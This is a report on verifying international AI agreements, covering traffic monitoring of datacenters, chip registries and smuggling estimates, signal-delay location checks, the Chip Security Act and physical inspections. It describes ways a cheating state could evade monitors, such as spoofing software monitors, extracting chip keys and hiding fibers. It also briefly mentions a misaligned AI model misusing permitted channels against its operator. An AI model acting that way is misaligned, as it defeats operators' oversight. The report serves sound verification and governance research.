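# Physical inspection and side-channel protection for AI datacenters: what enforceable monitoring would take

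## What has to be verified, and for whom

Verifying an AI agreement means checking whether states keep to the limits on AI they have accepted. Most proposals start from computing hardware, because data and algorithms copy easily and leave little trace, whereas a frontier AI system needs thousands of specialised chips in large buildings. TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced of these chips, according to *Verification of Frontier AI*, a June 2025 brief from the UN Scientific Advisory Board. Finding the buildings is not enough, because the same chips can do both permitted and forbidden work. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify rules about what datacenters compute, but would be able to after five years of serious effort. The UN brief reports expert estimates for hardware-based verification between states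 that range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

### Two states and a list of approved models

Suppose two rival states, each with leading AI companies, sign an agreement and declare their large datacenters. Companies may serve approved models to users from those sites, but nobody may train a model there without declaring it first. Each state wants to know whether the other is complying.

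A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model performs well, and inference uses the finished model to answer requests. The model reads and writes text in small pieces called tokens. Training and inference both run on AI chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), and often on the same ones, so an inspector who walks through the building cannot tell which is happening.

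Traffic between chips distinguishes training from inference more clearly. In large-scale training, many groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and work on different data. After every step they exchange corrections to the weights, called gradients, so that the copies stay identical. In inference, each copy answers its own requests and needs nothing from the others. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates the difference for DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights. At two bytes per gradient, each training step moves about 1.34 terabytes in each direction, or more than 100 gigabytes a second if a step takes ten seconds. A group of 72 chips serving the same model at 10,000 tokens per second per chip needs about 1.4 megabytes a second, which is roughly 100,000 times less.

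The gap between training and inference traffic may narrow. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks and learns from its scores, is mostly inference with a little conventional training. Some other training methods are designed to communicate rarely. When Sarbakysh and Moskvin tried one of these, DiLoCo, the total traffic between their two machines fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. Their monitor still detected the training because the remaining exchanges came in large spikes.

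### The layout of an AI cluster

A single NVIDIA DGX GB200 rack has 72 GPUs and 36 ordinary processors, according to the *DGX GB200* product page. NVLink, a short-range connection, links them closely enough to work as one machine. NVIDIA's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* groups eight racks into a scalable unit, which has 576 GPUs and needs 1.2 megawatts. The design extends to 128 racks and beyond. The reference site here has 128 racks, or sixteen scalable units, with 9,216 GPUs and a demand of about 19 megawatts.

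Three kinds of network run through such a site, as Cankaya (2026), in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, lays out:

| Network | What it connects | What it carries |
|---|---|---|
| Frontend | The machines and the outside world | User requests and answers, job instructions, administrators' log-ins |
| Storage fabric | The machines and the file systems | Training data, weights on their way in, saved copies of models in training |
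| Compute fabric | The chips with one another | Gradients and the intermediate results of calculations |

Some operators merge the frontend and storage networks, which makes it harder to tell what a given cable is for. The cable's material also affects how easily its signal can be copied. Datacenters use copper inside a rack, for runs of up to three to five metres, and optical fiber for longer runs. A simple glass splitter can copy the light in a fiber without disturbing it, which is how many network taps work. Copying a fast signal from copper requires active electronics and probably a chip vendor's help.

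In the reference case, the scalable unit is convenient to isolate. Once the weights have been loaded, a unit that only serves users needs only modest traffic across its boundary, whereas a training run spread over all sixteen units has to pass gradients between them. A verifier could therefore watch the boundary and leave the chips alone. The approach in *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is attractive because it works with chips that the verifier does not trust. The alternative, a complex chip that two hostile governments both trust, may be out of reach for a long time. Researchers have built sabotaged chips that differ from sound ones only in the chemical doping of the silicon, with no added circuitry for an inspector to find.

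### The prover and the verifier

The prover is the party that has to show its compliance, and the verifier is the party that checks it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) takes both terms from computer security. In the reference case, each state is the prover for its own datacenters and the verifier for its rival's.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a 2026 working draft by Cankaya, assumes that the prover and the verifier are each a government colluding with all its domestic companies, and that both have the best offensive hackers in the world. Assumptions this pessimistic are appropriate because a system that works only between states that trust each other would be of little use to these two.

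The verifier worries about undetected cheating, such as a hidden training run on part of the site or an unapproved model running under an approved name, while the prover worries about theft. The weights of a leading model fit in a file of some hundreds of gigabytes, and anyone who copies the file has the model. The site also holds source code, training data and users' private conversations. A verifier with unrestricted access to the machines could settle every question about compliance, but could also copy all of this material. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff and regard it as the central political challenge for some of the agreements they study.

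The fear of hidden jobs and the fear of leaked secrets call for different degrees of strictness. A prover that wants to run a sizeable hidden job has to get data in and results out, so a low limit on secret communication may be enough to make the job useless. Such a limit would not reassure a prover whose secrets pass through the verifier's equipment. Cankaya warns in a draft that even a few leaked bits could matter in that case.

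### Deterring a cheater who wants to stay hidden

Cryptographers have traditionally planned for two kinds of opponent. A semi-honest opponent follows the rules but tries to learn what it can from the messages it sees, while a malicious one may do anything. Protocols that protect against malicious opponents are inefficient. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell (2010) proposed a middle case, the covert adversary, which is willing to cheat but does not want to be caught. They had in mind settings such as business, politics and diplomacy.

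Their definition does not promise to prevent cheating. It sets a number ε between 0 and 1, the deterrence factor, and guarantees that honest parties detect an attempt to cheat with probability at least ε. Whether that is enough depends on the stakes. Cankaya's draft puts the condition as an inequality. With *q* for the chance of detection, *C* for the cost of being caught and *G* for the expected gain, cheating does not pay when

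*q* × *C* > *G*.

To deter violations, the loss from being caught has to exceed twice the gain if the verifier catches half of all attempts, and ten times the gain if it catches one in ten.

This version assumes that the cheater keeps the gain even when caught. Aumann and Lindell treat that as a separate question, and remark that robbing a bank is more tempting if a caught robber may keep the money. If detection also eliminates the gain, the condition relaxes to *q* × *C* > (1 − *q*) × *G*, so at a 50% chance of detection a penalty slightly larger than the gain is enough. A secret training run can fit either case, depending on when it is discovered. If the verifier discovers it in the first week, the cheater has very little, but by a month after the run ends the cheater has a finished model and any number of copies. The verifier therefore has to be quick as well as likely to detect the run.

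In ordinary computer security, an attacker can keep trying until it finds one hole the defender missed. A covert adversary has to stay hidden on every attempt, so the verifier needs to catch it only once. This makes spot checks powerful. If 1% of a site's records are false and each check reliably recognises a false one, 300 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one, however many records there are. However, the cheater can build a replica of the monitoring equipment and practise in secret until an attack works. Cankaya concedes this in a draft, but replies that the attack would still have to beat every layer of defence at once, each time it is used.

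Deterrence may not always work for AI. If a state believes that one secret model would give it a decisive and lasting lead, *G* may outweigh any penalty its rival could impose. *C* may also be small, because the rival has no response it is willing to use or because the cheater can plausibly blame a malfunction. When a record fails a check, the verifier cannot tell from the record whether the cause was fraud, a software error or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit. Treating every such fault as a violation will destroy the agreement, but ignoring them all will deter nobody. One commenter on Cankaya's draft argued that a patient cheater could hide within the normal rate of false alarms, as the verifier learns from them to ignore anomalies. The draft calls for an agreed procedure of escalating investigation but does not supply one, so it does not yet answer this objection. Another commenter raised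 the case of a misaligned AI model that misuses permitted channels against its operator's wishes. The threat of sanctions may not deter such a model.

### Four claims, from easiest to hardest

"Compliance" is too vague to build equipment for. A verifier in the reference case might want proof of four separate claims, each more demanding than the last.

The easiest claim to verify is that the chips are where the prover declared them. Inspectors can count them and compare them with a registry, and the UN brief lists the location of computing resources among the things that states could verify now or soon. Finding chips that nobody declared is the hard part. Even perfect monitoring of sixteen scalable units achieves little if a seventeenth is in an unknown warehouse. Baker and colleagues treat the search for hidden datacenters as a separate task, and warn that a regime is only as strong as its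 weakest part, since a sensible cheater will go where detection is least likely.

The next claim is that no large training run is taking place. Baker and colleagues define "large" as thousands of high-end chips working for several months. The whole reference site could do work on that scale, but a single scalable unit is too small. To check this claim, a verifier may only need to measure the volume of traffic, without reading it, though a small run inside one unit would go unnoticed.

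Traffic volume is not enough to establish that only approved models run, because two models of similar size produce similar traffic. The verifier needs evidence of which request went in and which answer came out, and that the approved weights turn one into the other. To check this, somebody has to repeat a sample of the calculations with weights that the verifier is not allowed to see. The result is fairly clear-cut, since a model is either on the approved list or not.

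The hardest claim to verify is that nobody uses approved models for banned purposes, such as running covert influence campaigns or helping unvetted people with biological weapons. The site, the model and the traffic all look normal, so only the meaning of the text reveals the violation. Cankaya's draft focuses on detecting this misuse, on the grounds that a system that could catch it by recomputing recorded work would also catch unapproved models and secret training. Commenters questioned this choice, arguing that software that judges meaning will make mistakes, and that a hard limit on computation or a list of models gives a cheater less room for excuses.

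The statistics of spot checks support the doubters, at least for rare misuse. The draft gives the example of a fleet of 200,000 GPUs that handles about 17 billion requests a day. If some 11,000 random checks in a day find nothing wrong, the verifier can be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the requests broke the rules, but that could still mean nearly five million violations a day. Sampling suits violations that require a large volume of computation, such as training, but a weapons programme might need only a few hundred good answers.

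The reference agreement, as written, requires verifying the claims about location, training and approved models. It does not ban particular uses, and adding such a ban would make verification considerably harder.

### Five stages of readiness

Proposals in this field range from a diagram to working equipment, and it is easy to mistake one for the other. Five stages help to keep them apart:

1. Design on paper: engineers have specified the part and argued that it should work.
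2. Bench prototype: someone has built it and run it in a laboratory or on a few machines, with at most simple attempts to fool it.
3. Adversarially tested pilot: it runs in a working datacenter while a skilled and well-funded team tries to defeat it.
4. Routine deployment: it runs at every site the agreement covers, and its operators know how often it fails and why.
5. Enforceable monitoring: the whole system detects violations reliably enough, and attributes them clearly enough, for states to act on the result.

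Sarbakysh and Moskvin built a bench prototype of a traffic monitor that correctly distinguished training from inference on four GPUs. However, the monitor ran as software on the prover's own machines, and they describe it as "trivially spoofable".

Enforceable monitoring depends partly on politics, so better equipment alone will not achieve it. In nuclear non-proliferation, the International Atomic Energy Agency does the checking and refers apparent violations to states, mainly through the UN Security Council, and those states must then decide how to respond. Similarly, a datacenter monitor that works well and is routinely deployed is still not enforceable if no government would act on its alarms.

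Most parts of a system for the reference case are still paper designs or bench prototypes. Many have not yet been built, and few have been tested against a determined attacker.

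## Finding and counting AI chips

A state could train a forbidden model in an undeclared building, so inspecting its declared sites proves little unless the verifier has independent reason to believe that few chips are elsewhere.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue for tracking chips through their supply chain instead of relying on finding secret datacenters. The supply chain is narrow, while secret datacenters may be hard to detect, and improving methods of distributed training let many sites work together. Scher and Thiergart warn that groups of perhaps 5,000 chips each could jointly carry out a large training run, so a verifier may have to monitor even fairly small sites.

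### Building the registry

A registry would start with a declaration. Each state lists every AI chip it holds above an agreed performance level, with its model, serial number and site, and inspectors check a sample of racks against the list. From then on, factories log each new chip before it leaves, and every sale, move, export and scrapping adds an entry. At fixed intervals the verifier works out how many chips the state should have:

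opening stock + chips made + imports − exports − confirmed scrap = expected stock.

The verifier then compares the expected stock with a physical count. If the count falls short, the verifier has to find out whether the missing chips are in a warehouse, in a scrapyard or at an undeclared site.

The opening declaration is the weakest entry in the registry, because no factory log exists to check it against. This problem shrinks over time as newer chips make up more of the stock. *AI chip sales*, a database from the research organisation Epoch AI, treats the last two years of shipments as a large majority of all AI computing power. If the stock multiplies by 2.5 every year, chips older than the registry make up 40% of it after one year and 16% after two. However, the old chips can still train whatever they could train before, and an agreement that slowed chip production would also slow the fall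 in their share.

Factory logs can count chips correctly but misidentify who receives them. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites the allegation that Huawei obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. A registry would have to identify the real buyer behind each order and cover factories inside the states it is meant to check. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, but a few percent of Nvidia's output could still equip a secret project.

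### How many chips there are, and how many go astray

Analysts usually express the world's stock of AI chips in H100-equivalents, after an Nvidia chip from 2022. A chip that does 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as an H100 counts as two. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total sold at more than 15 million. Epoch AI's April correction implies about 20 million. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. Extrapolating that growth suggests the total may be approaching 50 million by December 2026. The same page puts 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China.

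Epoch AI derives these totals from suppliers' revenue and estimated prices rather than by counting chips, so they could contain large errors. The April correction fixed one such error. Analysts had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from a category called "Other", which overstated the world total by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5%. Serial numbers should allow a treaty registry to count more accurately, but even a careful team acting in good faith can make an error of this size.

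US export controls are the closest thing so far to a test of whether a government can keep track of AI chips. The United States began restricting sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had still brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's. The 90% confidence interval is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

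Epoch AI based this figure on two estimates. On the export side, it added up the cases alleged in indictments and news investigations, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and scaled up the total to account for undetected smuggling. This gave a median of 530,000. On the Chinese side, it multiplied the number of vendors by the volume each one sells, which gave a median of 700,000.

The agreement between the export-side and market-side estimates is less reassuring than it looks. The export-side estimate depends heavily on the share of smuggling that is detected, which Epoch AI put anywhere from 10% to 80%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The market-side estimate borrows its method and several inputs from an earlier one by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank. CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings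 for restricted chips, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but it called these data patchy and likely unreliable.

Megaspeed, a cloud provider based in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between 2023 and November 2025, according to reporting that Epoch AI cites. When Nvidia catalogued the company's sites, it found hardware equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs, leaving about 50,000, more than a third of the imports, unaccounted for. The gap does not prove smuggling, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips reached China. A treaty verifier would face the same ambiguity, and the government able to resolve it might be the one hiding the chips.

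### What a 2% error could hide

If a state declares one million chips and the verifier can estimate the stock only to within 2%, 20,000 chips could be missing without the verifier noticing.

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. If a training run achieves 40% of that speed, 20,000 missing H100s could perform about 7 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations for Meta's largest model of that year, which has 405 billion weights. The missing chips could repeat that run in about eight weeks. Epoch AI counts a B200, a later Nvidia chip, as roughly 2.5 H100s, so 20,000 missing B200s could perform about 1.7 × 10²⁶ operations in the same 100 days.

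A hidden fleet of 20,000 chips would not match the leading companies' largest projects. Epoch AI estimates that the largest single datacenter had 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024 and 300,000 by June 2025, with the record doubling every seven months. A hidden fleet matters more if an agreement holds everyone else back, because the cheater then competes with leading models that have stopped improving. Better algorithms would also let the same chips train a stronger model each year.

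The acceptable error therefore depends on the smallest fleet the verifier needs to detect. To notice 5,000 missing chips, the verifier's count must be accurate to within 0.5% in a stock of one million and 0.025% in a stock of 20 million. Random errors partly cancel out across many sites, but systematic errors do not, as when every chip in a resold server is counted twice.

Spot checks alone cannot close this gap. Randomly sampling registry entries will soon expose a site that lists chips it does not have, but it cannot find chips that were never registered.

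### Looking for undeclared sites

To find unregistered chips, the verifier needs evidence that does not depend on the prover's list. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods by the access they require. Five need little or no cooperation from the suspected state: remote sensing, energy monitoring, customs analysis, financial intelligence and whistleblowers. Three require consent: inspections of datacenters, chip factories and AI developers. The remaining two, location tracking and activity reports from the chips, depend on rules about hardware.

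The sizes in this table are rough judgements, since nobody has tested these methods against a state that is hiding a datacenter.

| Evidence | What size of site it can reveal | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Factory records | Any size, if the factory logs every chip | Front companies; factories outside the registry |
| Customs records | Large flows between countries; a single shipment only if officers open it | False papers; small consignments; withheld statistics |
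| Supplier records | A customer with thousands more chips than its buildings can hold | Resale through several owners |
| Satellite and infrared images | New, purpose-built sites; no tested minimum | Converted or underground buildings; many small sites |
| Electricity use | Probably sites of tens of megawatts; no tested minimum | Private generators; a shared industrial supply; state control of the data |
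| Financial intelligence | Purchases of tens of millions of dollars or more | Shell companies; secret state budgets |
| Tips from insiders | Any size, though larger sites have more potential informants | A small, loyal or frightened staff |

Trade statistics have already revealed possible chip smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The mismatch is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, but does not show where they went. It was visible only because both countries published figures, and a state hiding chips could stop publishing them. Individual shipments are easier to disguise. In October 2026, US authorities arrested a man whom they accuse of sending more than $300 million of servers to China with paperwork that listed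 Malaysia and Singapore as the destinations, according to El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026).

Suppliers can compare what a customer buys with what it could plausibly use. US prosecutors allege, in an indictment of several employees of the server maker Supermicro, that one buyer lacked the capacity to store or use the servers it ordered, and that most of them went on to China. Epoch AI estimates that the alleged diversion involved about 80,000 chips worth $2.5 billion. At that price, 20,000 chips would cost more than $600 million, which is hard to spend without leaving a financial trail. The nonprofit C4ADS (2026), which investigates illicit networks, traced routes through university purchases and Southeast Asian transshipment and mapped the ownership of a $4.6 billion chip importer. Tracing money works less well against a state that buys from its own factories with its own funds.

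No published test seems to establish the smallest AI site that satellite imagery or power data can reveal. Baker and colleagues class satellite images as a supplement to more robust methods, and the reference site's power needs suggest why. Its 20,000 GPUs fill about 35 scalable units and need about 42 megawatts. A new building of that size, with its own substation and rows of cooling equipment, should be conspicuous from above. Because nearly all the electricity turns into heat, an infrared sensor may also show whether the site is running. But if the prover splits the chips among ten existing factories, each needs only about 4 megawatts, which could pass for ordinary industrial use. On-site generators would keep even that load out of the grid's records.

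Images are more useful when the verifier already suspects a particular site. A tip from an insider can identify such a site, and may be the only evidence that works equally well for a warehouse and a bunker. The US Senate has passed a bill that would pay informants 10% to 30% of the fines collected from chip smugglers, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. An informant inside a rival state would take a far greater risk, and protecting such people is a separate problem.

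### Checking a chip's location by signal delay

A registry entry records where a chip was on the day of the entry. Location verification is a way to recheck that location remotely. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), compared several methods and found those based on signal delay the most promising.

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the procedure. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a signal. The chip replies with a message signed by a secret cryptographic key, which proves which chip it is, and the server measures how long the reply took. No signal travels faster than light, so if *t* is the time for the round trip and *c* the speed of light, the chip's distance *d* cannot exceed a limit:

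*d* ≤ *c* × *t* / 2.

Suppose an owner declares that a chip is in southern Malaysia, and a landmark in nearby Singapore receives the chip's signed reply 4 milliseconds after sending a request. The chip is then at most 600 kilometres from the landmark. It cannot be in China, because the Chinese island of Hainan is roughly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore and a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds. The true limit is usually tighter, because light in optical fiber travels at about two thirds of its speed in a vacuum, but a cautious verifier would still use the higher speed in case the prover has a faster link.

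A slow reply proves very little about where a chip is. If the reply takes 30 milliseconds, the chip could be in China or next door on a congested network. The prover can add delay to make a chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer. If a chip never replies, the verifier has a reason to inspect in person but no evidence of the chip's location.

The guarantee also depends on the key staying secret. Scher and Thiergart point out that a prover who extracts it can fake the chip's location. A small computer near the landmark could sign the replies while the chip works elsewhere. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy paper in favour of location checks, concedes that purely software-based versions are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware. It argues that they would still deter large-scale smuggling, because smugglers would have to fake the locations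 of many thousands of chips. That argument is reasonable for smugglers, but a state that had learned to extract keys from one chip model might be able to do the same across a whole fleet.

Precision is a more basic problem for the reference agreement. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) puts the accuracy of location checks at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That accuracy is enough for export controls, which depend mainly on which country a chip is in. In the reference case, both states may own chips, and the verifier needs to know whether a chip is still in its declared hall. A prover could move it to a secret building ten miles away and still pass every check. Even a perfect location check would not show what the chip is computing, or who is using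 it over the internet from another country.

### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

The US Congress is close to requiring some form of tracking for exported chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act 42–0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet passed the package or published its final text, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

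The committee's version requires less than its supporters' talk of tracking suggests. It gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. Periodic audits at the buyer's site would qualify, as would location checks based on signal delay. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" does not mean random, so an owner who knows the date could rearrange the evidence before the auditors arrive. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection applies to any inspection regime. The bill also does not require a kill switch to disable chips. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, another advocacy paper, quotes a clause that rules out reading the text as requiring one.

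The chip industry has been inconsistent about what is feasible. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, has since said that Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

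Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, generally available since May 2026, already does part of the job. Datacenter operators install it on their servers. It sends readings from the chips to a cloud service that Nvidia runs, and uses communication delays to estimate the chips' locations. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that it works on three generations of chips but can cryptographically confirm the identity of only the newest two, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The software was optional at first, and Jacobs doubted in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that it would do much against smuggling, because operators could decline it.

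On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips, known as "neoclouds", to use the software, but it gave no start date. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that Nvidia plans physical checks after delivery but has disclosed no penalties for refusing. The software covers more than 100,000 GPUs, a small fraction of the world's stock.

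Neither the Act nor the software would give two rival states a registry. Both target chips abroad, while most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States, so China would learn almost nothing from them about American compliance. Neither would cover the chips that China makes for itself.

China has also objected to the idea of tracking chips. In July 2025, its cyber regulator summoned Nvidia over what it called "serious security issues" with the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited unnamed American experts who had supposedly found that Nvidia's chips could report their location and be shut down remotely, according to *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025). PC Gamer's *Nvidia's AI chips can reportedly be tracked* reports that Nvidia denied its chips contain backdoors or kill switches. The regulator has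 also questioned Nvidia over whether location-tracking features could give the United States a way into secure systems, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*.

The absence of a kill switch addresses only part of this objection. Fleet Intelligence still sends data from inside a datacenter to an American company, and a Chinese operator cannot independently confirm that Nvidia collects nothing else. A version acceptable to both states would probably need landmark servers that they run jointly, code that each can inspect, and a way to show that the chip sends only its signed reply.

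## Inspecting buildings and hardware

Remote location checks cannot show whether a chip is still in its declared hall, so inspectors have to check in person. At the reference site, they would confirm that all the declared chips, and no others, are present. They would also look for added hardware that could carry data past the verifier's monitors. Scher and Thiergart expect that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if states let them in, and argue that physical access can often substitute for technical tools that are not ready.

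More thorough inspections disrupt the site more. The table lists eight levels of inspection. The price of $4 million a rack is MIRI's assumption, and the other entries for downtime and cost are rough judgements.

| Inspection | What it can find | What it misses | Downtime | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the building with its plans | Hidden rooms; undeclared power lines and pipes | Anything inside the machines | None | Surveyors' time |
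| Control every entrance | Racks and servers moving in or out | Pocket-sized objects; data leaving by cable | Short delays to deliveries | Guards around the clock |
| Install cameras and seals | Unrecorded access to the racks | Changes made before sealing | Only during repairs | Low per device, plus regular checks |
| Count racks and chips | Missing or surplus machines | Altered machines with correct labels | Little, if servers stay closed | Inspectors' time |
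| Trace cables | Visible links that bypass the taps | Fibers inside solid objects; radio and sound | Little | Inspectors' time |
| Open sampled servers | Undeclared drives, antennas and transmitters | Devices built into legitimate parts | Hours to a day for each machine | Lost computing time |
| X-ray sampled parts | Extra or substituted components | Changes to individual transistors | Until the part returns or a spare replaces it | Laboratory time and spares |
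| Take sampled parts apart | Much of what a laboratory knows to look for | Harmful circuits that look legitimate | Permanent for that part | Up to $4 million for a whole rack |

### Walls, gates and seals

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks buildings through a procedure called design information verification. A state reports the floor plan of each nuclear facility, and inspectors compare it with the building during and after construction. Most of their tools are simple, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023): their eyes, length measurements, satellite images and sometimes equipment that can detect changes to a room or to rooms underneath it. Baker and colleagues suggest using the same procedure to check that a datacenter has no hidden rooms for undeclared chips.

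Nearly all of this procedure carries over to datacenters, because the same physical checks can find a hidden room there as in a nuclear plant. The room would also need power and cooling. One scalable unit draws about 1.2 megawatts, or 6% of the reference site's demand, so inspectors who follow the power lines and cooling pipes may find a room that their measurements missed. Existing datacenters are harder to check than new ones because inspectors can no longer watch the floor being laid. MIRI proposes detecting tunnels dug later with a plate of tempered glass under each rack, which shatters if anyone drills through it.

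The closest precedent for the entrances is the monitoring of missile factories under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 and START, the 1991 treaty on long-range weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union applied it at three sites in total. Thirty monitors lived and worked near the factory but did not enter it. Anything large enough to contain a banned missile had to leave through a few designated gates, with advance notice. There the monitors measured it, weighed it or, if necessary, X-rayed it. A fence with sensors or cameras covered the rest of the perimeter. The rules also banned unobstructed underground passages out of the site and required advance notice for cranes and incoming helicopters.

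A guarded perimeter would also make it hard to bring a rack into a datacenter or take one out unnoticed. It would be much less effective against small objects. Unlike a missile, which fills a large vehicle, a chip fits in a briefcase, and a drive holding a leading model's weights fits in a pocket. Guards would therefore have to search people as well as vehicles. The weights can also leave through a cable, so the verifier would still need to monitor the cables.

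MIRI treats guarding as the first layer of defence, because without it the prover could tamper with every other layer. It proposes fences, motion sensors, guards from several countries and unannounced inspections, possibly by teams whose members come from different organisations and watch one another. MIRI does not expect the metal enclosures around the racks to be the main expense once the budget includes guards and inspectors.

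Seals and cameras let inspectors rely on one inspection until the next. The IAEA puts nuclear material in tamper-indicating containers, under its own cameras, or both. If these show that nobody has touched the material, the last count still holds and inspectors can visit less often. According to Baker, the agency checked about 25,000 seals a year in 2019 and 2020. The cameras also need protection, so the IAEA puts tamper-indicating devices on them and authenticates their data.

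For electronics that the verifier supplies, MIRI suggests a casing of transparent resin mixed with reflective particles. The verifier records where the particles lie, and anyone who cut the resin open would have to recreate the exact pattern to hide the tampering. The casing reveals only tampering after manufacture, so the verifier must be sure the device is trustworthy before sealing it.

Seals suit a nuclear storage site better than a working datacenter. Nuclear material may sit untouched for months, but datacenter technicians have to open racks to replace failed parts, and each repair breaks a seal. The prover would have to log every repair, and either a camera would have to record it or an inspector would have to watch it.

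### Counting machines and following cables

To check that no chips have gone missing, inspectors pick serial numbers at random from the prover's declaration, and the operator has to show them the matching chips. Baker anticipates two ways of cheating. An operator might claim that a missing chip has just left for another site, so the rules could require a site to keep each chip for a minimum time before shipping it. An operator might also move undeclared chips from room to room ahead of the inspectors, so the inspectors would post someone at the exits and examine whatever leaves.

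Short notice makes it harder to remove equipment before an inspection. The IAEA used to give 24 hours' notice of some inspections, but under stronger agreements called Additional Protocols it can give two hours or less. Two hours is probably too little time to remove eight racks unnoticed, but more than enough to pull out a memory stick.

A serial number on a label does not reliably identify the chip. When a server is closed, inspectors can read a chip's identity only through software that the prover controls. A chip count is therefore more convincing if inspectors also open a few servers and look at the parts.

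Cable tracing is easiest around a scalable unit that only serves users, because only a handful of optical links need to cross its boundary. Inspectors can follow each one to its tap and ask the operator to explain any other links they find. This will find careless or crude bypasses, but MIRI warns that an optical fiber is less than a millimetre thick, so the prover could hide one inside practically any solid object. MIRI expects inspectors could check most of a site's units at this superficial level.

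Counting physical items has a good record in nuclear inspections. Baker concludes that no state has tried to divert a significant quantity of material from a declared facility under comprehensive IAEA safeguards. States that wanted weapons, such as Iraq and North Korea, used secret facilities instead. This is another reason for a verifier to keep looking for undeclared chips.

### Opening, X-raying and destroying hardware

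Taking a server apart requires shutting it down, but it lets inspectors find ordinary components that the prover did not declare. MIRI gives the example of an extra hard drive, which could preserve a secret job through any memory wipes that the agreement requires at set times. Ultrasonic transmitters should also be fairly easy to recognise, because they have no legitimate use in an AI server and must be exposed to the air to send sound through it.

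There seems to be no conclusive published measurement of how much computing time would be lost to these checks. For a rough estimate, Baker assumes that examining one chip puts 100 chips out of use for a day. On that assumption, examining 299 chips a year at the reference site would take up about 0.9% of its annual capacity. Nuclear operators already accept considerable disruption from inspections. At a large facility, the yearly stocktaking can occupy up to ten inspectors for one to two weeks, and facilities tend to shut down for it.

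X-rays can reveal some devices hidden inside parts that belong in a server, which opening the server would not expose. SAE International's *Techniques for Suspect/Counterfeit EEE Parts Detection by Radiological Test Methods* covers both flat X-ray images and three-dimensional scans. Inspectors compare a part's internal construction with that of a known-good example or, if they have none, compare supposedly identical parts with one another.

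Some security standards for AI developers already require checks of this kind. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out requirements for Security Level 5, which is meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable attackers. It concentrates on measures that take a long time to arrange, such as construction and hardware procurement. According to MIRI, the standard's SR-10 and SR-5(2) controls require component checks that include X-ray examination, material analysis and electrical testing.

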